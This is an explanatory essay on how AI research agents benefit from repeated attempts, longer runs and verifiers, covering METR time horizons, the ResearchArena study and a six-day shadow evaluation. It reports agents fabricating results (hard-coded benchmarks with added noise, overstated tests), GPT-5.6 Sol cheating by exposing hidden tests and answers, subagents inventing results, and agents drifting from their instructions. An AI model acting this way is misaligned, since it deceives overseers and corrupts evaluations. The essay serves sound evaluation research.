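*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap in mathematics between producing correct answers and selecting them. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, this rose to 98.44%. The researchers then selected one answer per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

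### Proofs, scores and papers

Repeated attempts work best for formal proofs. Stroebl and colleagues call proof checkers oracle verifiers because they never accept a wrong proof. Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended problem, failed attempts cost only money. This is how GPT-6 Astra, which solved two FrontierMath Erdős problems in single attempts, could reach five with repeated attempts.

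A benchmark score is also easy to obtain, but it covers only the benchmark's own cases. In OWE-Bench, the agents' final work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Still, picking the best of eight attempts by visible score gained 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. On software tasks, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain, partly because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

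In laboratory science, even scoring an attempt is slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent can't make up for unreliability by running 10,000 clinical trials and keeping the best one.

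A research paper has no single score, so its reader has to judge whether the experiments happened as described, whether they support the conclusion and whether the conclusion matters. A paper can now cost as little as $15 to produce, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which also warns that models still fabricate results and miss hidden errors. If AI reviewers could judge papers reliably, agents could write hundreds and discard the bad ones.

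### AI review with and without the code

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, using a simple harness called ResearchArena. They gave topics from 13 areas of computer science to three agents: Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent followed short guidelines to choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Three trials of each agent on each topic produced 117 papers, at about $9 each.

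The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing AI system, first judged the papers on their text alone. It gave those by Claude Code, a cheap agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave the average human submission to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

However, the reviewer was poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. It favoured accepting 76 of 100 papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52 of 100 that the conference had rejected. If 5% of papers are good, and a verifier accepts 76% of the good ones and 52% of the rest, only 7% of the papers it accepts will be good. The reviewer may be somewhat better than this, since conference decisions are inconsistent and some of the 52 may have deserved acceptance. It also favoured accepting a smaller share of the agents' papers: 41% of Claude Code's, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

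The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Seeing the files probably explains part of the drop, but the reviewers and their instructions had also changed. The choice of reviewer made a larger difference. Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.9, and Kimi Code gave them 5.7.

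The researchers' own inspection is stronger evidence that the text alone is not enough to judge a paper. They found that the reported results or settings did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. One Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs when the files supported only 20. In a Kimi Code paper, the agent had written the benchmark results into the code in advance and added random variation to make them look like separate runs. A reviewer who saw only the manuscript would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

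A reviewer with access to the files still has to judge whether an honest experiment was worth running. Zhang and colleagues considered about half of the papers underpowered, for example because the agent had used one small dataset or a single random seed. Codex avoided most fabrication partly by running very small studies. Both kinds of AI review also gave papers credit for admitting negative results, which the researchers say human reviewers would not count as a strength.

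Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The highest average score from the reviewers who saw the code was 6, below the bar of 8 set in the instructions. That bar was harsh, since the conference's human reviewers gave its accepted papers an average of only 6.5. All three models now have successors, so the fabrication rates in particular may be out of date.

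Zhang and colleagues also argue that compute is not the bottleneck. They reran Codex on the eight topics that needed a GPU, using much faster H100 hardware, with three trials per topic and a matched budget. Its average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. The decrease could easily be chance, as changes on individual topics ranged from a gain of 0.22 to a loss of 1.00, but the faster hardware clearly brought no large benefit. Codex tended to plan small studies, and faster hardware does little for an agent that doesn't plan larger ones. Only Codex was tested, so another agent might have used the hardware better. More time might also have helped.

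### Do longer runs keep paying?

A researcher can also spend a budget on one long run. The formulas for independent attempts don't apply to that run, because the agent can build on what it has already learned.

In 2024, human experts gained more from extra time than AI agents did. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) gave agents and 61 human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems, with a way to score their progress. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split among several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found a very good one. Agents were therefore strongest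 when a few quick, lucky attempts were enough.

Agents now make much better use of long runs. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit, and every model scored higher with more time. Each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. OWE-Bench has no human competitors, so it doesn't show whether people still gain more from extra time.

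Cole and colleagues also compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever half-length run scored better on the visible cases. They tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on five tasks. The full-length run won by 5.7 points on average, and would have won by 3.4 even if a perfect verifier had chosen between the shorter runs, so on these tasks the extra time helped more than a second attempt. The gains slowed towards the end. On two tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and only 2 in the last quarter, and one more hour added half a point.

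Agents also plan around the time they expect to have. When the researchers told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found a similar effect in machine-learning engineering, where an agent's results after the same number of hours varied with the total time it had been told it would have.

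Extra time is especially useful when the agent can use it to test its work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training another model, and the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for that model. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased the score of an agent running Kimi K3 from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent could find out how hard a task was only by running the other model on it, and the longer limit gave it time to do this and adjust the task.

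The evidence from work closer to open-ended research is less encouraging. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining compute on retries, debugging and similar experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine agents on open scientific problems and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work. That comparison is weak because the slowest agents may have been worse overall. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same coding agent with the same model. Runs that used more of their compute tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But cause and effect could be the other way round, since an agent may keep going because its search is going well.

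An astronomy task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) suggests why the findings differ. When agents lacked key information about the task, a larger budget lowered their average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. When they had some of that information, a larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With full instructions, every run already matched the reference result, so extra time made no difference. More time therefore helps only if an agent can tell when its approach is wrong. The agent also has to keep working. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent stopped seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

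### Can better verifiers solve the problem?

Optimists can reply that verifiers are improving too, and that even small improvements are valuable when most results are bad. In the worked example, cutting false acceptances from 20% to 1% improved the system far more than any number of extra attempts could. Developers can also use compute for checking instead of more attempts.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) uses verifiers, which are models trained to score each candidate answer. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only rarely, which a majority vote would miss, and the method needs little enough compute to be practical. *T1* (2025) gives the verifier tools to filter out wrong answers. It also proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that a verifier that catches more wrong answers makes the final choice more likely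 to be right. For research papers, the equivalent is a reviewer that reruns the code and compares the output with the text. Such a reviewer could catch many of the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found by hand.

Training a verifier to judge whether a study was well designed or worth doing is harder, because it requires many examples with trustworthy labels. These are easy to get for mathematics problems with known answers, but labels for papers have to come from reviewers, who often disagree, or from later work that may take years to confirm or refute the result. So verifiers will probably improve sooner at catching fabricated numbers and broken code than at recognising important results.

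A good verifier could also make the agent itself more reliable. Developers can train the model on the attempts that the verifier accepted, which raises p and reduces the need for retries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k does not limit what an agent can achieve after such training. But the training also reinforces wrong attempts that the verifier accepted. Stroebl and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. Cole and colleagues suspect that something like this could explain why Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones, about twice the typical gap, though they have not tested the idea.

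## Why do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

The chance that a single attempt succeeds, the p in the formulas for repeated attempts, usually falls as a task gets longer. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and every step is another chance to fail. If all 100 steps of a project must succeed and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the project 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes a 100-step project 90% of the time and a 1,000-step project 37% of the time.

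This calculation treats every error as fatal, but many aren't. An agent whose program crashes can read the error message and fix the bug. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Its success on long tasks therefore depends on how often errors go unrepaired, as silent bugs often do.

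For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, researchers read 63 transcripts of agent runs. They found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information without being told to.

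Trying to correct errors can also introduce new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which prompting models to reconsider their answers made them change some correct answers to wrong ones. In other experiments it describes, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without reasoning first, even when the models were given all the knowledge and plans they needed. Qwen3's accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn when its reasoning mode was on. Over several days, an agent may also lose track of its instructions, which would make later steps riskier than earlier ones.

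### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model of these failures. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of work for a skilled person. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For a task of length t,

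success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the length of task an agent can complete at any other success rate. If the success rate is p, then

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

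Ord took the constant-failure-rate model's good fit to METR's early data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than this model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

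### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current task suite contains 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

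success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the task length where it crosses 80%. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

These measurements allow a test of the half-life model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from half-life |
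|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

Ord used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are close to the prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 falls short of it, based on the figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and even that is below the prediction.

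However, one agent's figures are weak evidence. A January 2026 post by one of the original study's main authors describes the method's limitations (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also fits each curve with only two parameters, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at short tasks. That could explain part of the wide gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons. In March 2026, the month it corrected a mistake in its fitting, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. The 80% horizon is slightly longer than the half-life model predicts.

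The original study found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the half-life model predicts they would be about three times shorter.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and this alone could widen the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. At 40 minutes, the agent succeeds on 97% of the easy tasks and 63% of the hard ones, an average of 80%. At three hours, it succeeds on 88% of the easy tasks and about 12% of the hard ones, an average of 50%. If every task had a half-life of three hours, the 50% horizon would be the same, but the 80% horizon would be 58 minutes instead of 40. The mix widens the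 gap because the hard tasks lower the average success rate early and the easy ones slow its later decline.

METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results show unreliability. GPT-5 may have lacked the capability to do the tasks it always failed, and a lower error rate per step might not have helped.

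Other researchers have tried to find out whether the failure rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds one number, k, to the half-life model:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which would make it about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. In February 2026 Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate.

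Ord may have given up the idea of a constant failure rate too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises. So nobody can tell from the curve alone whether an agent becomes more or less error-prone as it works. Ord had raised the possibility of a mix of tasks with different failure rates in a footnote to his original paper.

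Repeating a task seems to reduce an agent's chance of success less than lengthening the task by the same factor. If the failure rate were constant, an agent would be as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task with the same hourly failure rate, because both require two hours without failure. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. By the same reasoning, the 50% horizon should be four times shorter if four runs must all succeed. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

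One explanation is that agents become more error-prone as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton concluded. Another is that the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty. Zhao found that data on five frontier models from METR's older task suite contradicted a constant or falling failure rate, but the result for the newer suite depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's analysis also assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks, which METR's data can't confirm.

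*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this more directly by varying the length of tasks of the same kind, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as it would with a constant failure rate. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. So errors do compound, at least in controlled tasks that differ mainly in length. METR's longer tasks are usually also harder, so compounding error probably explains only part of the decline there.

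OpenAI's internal success rates also fall more slowly than a single half-life would predict. TechRadar reports that they drop from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. With a single half-life, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving 21%.

### How quickly horizons have grown

Agents have quickly become able to complete longer tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50% horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original study found a doubling time of roughly seven months from 2019 onwards, but growth has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, and the change of tasks alone reduced its estimate of the doubling time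 since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

The measurements have become less precise as agents have improved. To find an agent's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. The confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

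Rule-breaking adds to the uncertainty. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

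| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Counting the runs as failures makes the most sense for research, where a result obtained by reading the answer is worthless, but it may understate what the model could have done within the rules.

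On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

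### Why software tasks may not represent research

The tasks behind the established horizons are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work. Because they are scored automatically, they require little value judgment. None involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A research agent may have to ration experiments, as the agents planning greenhouse crops did, and it may get only one attempt at some of them.

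Automatic scoring also makes the tasks similar to the ones developers train their models on. METR pointed out in its January post that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

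Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform in, for example, an experiment that depends on reading a microscope image.

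Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate an 80% horizon for real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times longer than the Google estimate and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take people with about as much context as a new hire. An expert who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time, so 16 minutes of that expert's work could correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale. Even after that adjustment, the benchmark horizons would be about four times longer than Google's and three times longer than OpenAI's.

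### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% threshold itself. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people online. Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and he argues that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it. Some people had said that Mythos "broke" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that a threshold of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement. He added that nobody had data on success rates of 95% or 99%.

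METR chose a 50% success rate because the horizon is easiest to estimate at that level. In its January post, METR warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. Some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But the choice of threshold has made little difference to how fast the horizon grows. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. The half-life model would explain this, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

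Marcus's claims about what agents can do reliably today are better supported. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If agents succeed 80% of the time on a typical one, their success rate can be at most 20 points higher on an easier task but up to 80 points lower on a harder one, so the variation pulls the average below 80%. The same analysis finds that correcting for this delays trend-based forecasts by at most about a year.

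A 50% success rate is also more useful for some work than Marcus's objection suggests. If attempts are independent and a proof checker can recognise a correct result, five attempts at 50% give a 97% chance of at least one correct result. An agent that analyses an open-ended experiment has no such checker, so the lack of data at a 99% success rate matters a great deal for that work.

METR can't easily supply those data, because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Extrapolating from the existing data doesn't settle how long the 99% horizon is either. Ord found that a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well. For an agent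 with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 50 seconds.

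## What happens when an agent directs its own research for days?

Unlike most of METR's tasks, an open research question has no score to aim for. A researcher has to decide what to try first, when to give up on it and whether the result is good enough. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University with members at the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents on such questions. They gave each agent the main question of an unpublished paper and six days to answer it. The people who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's answer.

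### Shadow evaluations

The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing what they found. The model can't have memorised the answer, and the agent can't look it up. The reviewers have spent months on the question, so they can judge an answer in more depth than a conference reviewer who has a few hours and may not know the topic well. Many forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research in a similar way, with researchers handing over whole projects and judging the results.

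The trial is part of CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy, real-world tasks. Kapoor and colleagues, who run it, argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and usually have small budgets. CRUX runs only a few tests but studies each closely. After this trial, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

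Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS. One concerned the personas of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Suppose a researcher trains a model briefly on cheerful text and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible weights, and moving the model in that direction should make it more cheerful. The agent had to test whether such directions form a structured space of traits that researchers can measure, adjust separately and combine, and whether they affect some behaviour that the training hadn't targeted.

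The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. It reads labelled rows, such as past patients with known diagnoses, and predicts labels for new rows without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the true diagnoses arrive later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly, such as when a laboratory switches units. The alarm also had to use a feature of this kind of model that ordinary models lack.

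Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, set to reason at length, in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had a Linux computer, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credit and separate credit for GPUs. Each could delegate tasks to subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions, and could check its remaining time and money at any point. Each could also have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form.

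The original authors had worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they considered sufficient. Reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
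| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Model credit used | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU credit used | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |

Conferences of this rank also reject most human submissions, so how the agents produced these papers is more informative than the verdicts alone.

### Six ideas in fourteen hours

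The agent with the TabPFN question began well. It read the literature thoroughly and proposed looking for warning signs inside the model, for example in how it distributes attention over the labelled rows. Nguyen found the agent's initial hypotheses reasonable and recognised some of his own team's early ideas in them.

It then tested them badly. The agent took real tables but introduced its own changes to the data, so its tests covered only the kinds of change it had thought of. Within fourteen hours it had considered six approaches and rejected all of them. It then decided to argue that no such detector could exist, although it still had more than 100 hours before the deadline to look for a seventh approach or test the six more thoroughly.

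To keep an agent from settling so early, the harness did not let it start writing in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The subagent refused twice and then approved, and the agent committed to its main finding about 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

For the rest of the run, the agent worked competently on the wrong project. It traced repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines to a missing system directory and fixed the fault. When an experiment on a second tabular model seemed to overturn its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It also took the draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a weak reject. It declared the work finished with three and a half hours left. The researchers gave it another 24 hours, which it used to revise the same paper. It submitted the final version with two hours and 59%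 of its model credit left.

Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the internal signals the agent tried don't work, but he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work. The paper also proposed an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals. It did better than two established methods on artificial changes, but on real ones its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nguyen considered the alarm largely a copy of earlier work.

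### Why the remaining days didn't help

The TabPFN agent made its decisive mistake on the first day, so the question is why it didn't correct the mistake in the next five. Kirgis and colleagues found five weaknesses in the logs, and the personas agent had them too.

Both agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The personas agent built its paper on five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without giving a good reason for choosing them, and its results didn't hold up when it extended the set to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model that has just trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the training could appear successful even if little else about the model's behaviour had changed. Africa called the experimental choices "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made them after seeing the results.

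The agents struggled to repair ideas that had failed. A researcher might redesign a weak experiment, find a stronger test of the same idea or ask the question differently. The agents mostly added qualifications and claimed less. Africa saw the personas agent's hypotheses become "narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Claiming less is the honest response to weak evidence when time has run out, but these agents had days left. The trial's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

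Neither agent threw away its work and started again, which it could have done even without a better idea. Both backtracked in small ways, by rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The harness allowed a restart, since an agent could have given a new subagent the original question without mentioning the failed attempts, and both agents routinely used subagents for other jobs. But the instructions may have discouraged restarting, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

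Both agents also left resources unused that might have allowed better experiments. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Each agent finished with more than half its model credit unspent, although the instructions encouraged it to spend the credit. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, so the agent that left seven hours unused at the original deadline could have done more with them than it seems to have assumed. A similar problem occurred on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, where people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

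The agents also followed their instructions less and less as the days passed, which the team calls instruction drift. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Each agent had one $60 credit for the best outside reviewing tool, and only one agent used it. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, which can drop an instruction such as the page limit from the agent's record.

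### Fourteen rejections

The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft. It gave the personas paper 3 out of 10 in the first review and 4 in each of the next three, while the number of weaknesses it listed grew from 10 to 20. It gave the TabPFN paper 4 out of 10 in all ten reviews.

These reviews contained much of what the human experts later wrote. The subagent and Africa both objected that the agent had picked its traits by hand. Nguyen objected that the agent had inferred a general impossibility from a few failures, and the subagent had already pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists. The agents therefore had the most important criticisms in writing while they still had time to act on them.

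They may have failed to act partly because the reviews didn't rank weaknesses by importance. Africa listed seven weaknesses and Nguyen five. The subagent's last review of the personas paper listed 20, mixing serious ones with many minor ones. An agent that treats all 20 as equally important can fix a dozen and still have a paper that rests on five arbitrary traits. The scores were also too generous, since a weak reject suggests that a paper needs improvement, and both papers needed replacing.

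The agents also gave too much weight to the only favourable reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting both agents' papers, but in the ResearchArena study it had also favoured accepting about half of a sample of rejected human papers. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although the subagent and the other outside tools were much more critical.

Better criticism might not have been enough, because a verifier improves results only if the agent responds to a rejection by trying something substantially different. These agents kept revising the same attempt, and revising the text doesn't fix a study whose basic design is wrong.

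Kirgis and colleagues see a reason for optimism here. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research that agents can't yet avoid producing, developers could use the reviews to train better agents. However, both papers were bad, so the trial doesn't show whether the subagent could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper, in which case its reviews would be no use for training.

### The engineering worked

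The agents did all the engineering for the research. They set up GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own software environments and retrieved reviews from websites and by email. The only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the trial, eleven collaborators had answered a question about likely problems, and nine of them expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

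The team also found no significant reward hacking, such as hiding experiments or misrepresenting data to support a more attractive conclusion. Seven of the eleven had expected selective reporting, but the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

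Africa thought one result in the personas paper was significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers doesn't have this effect.

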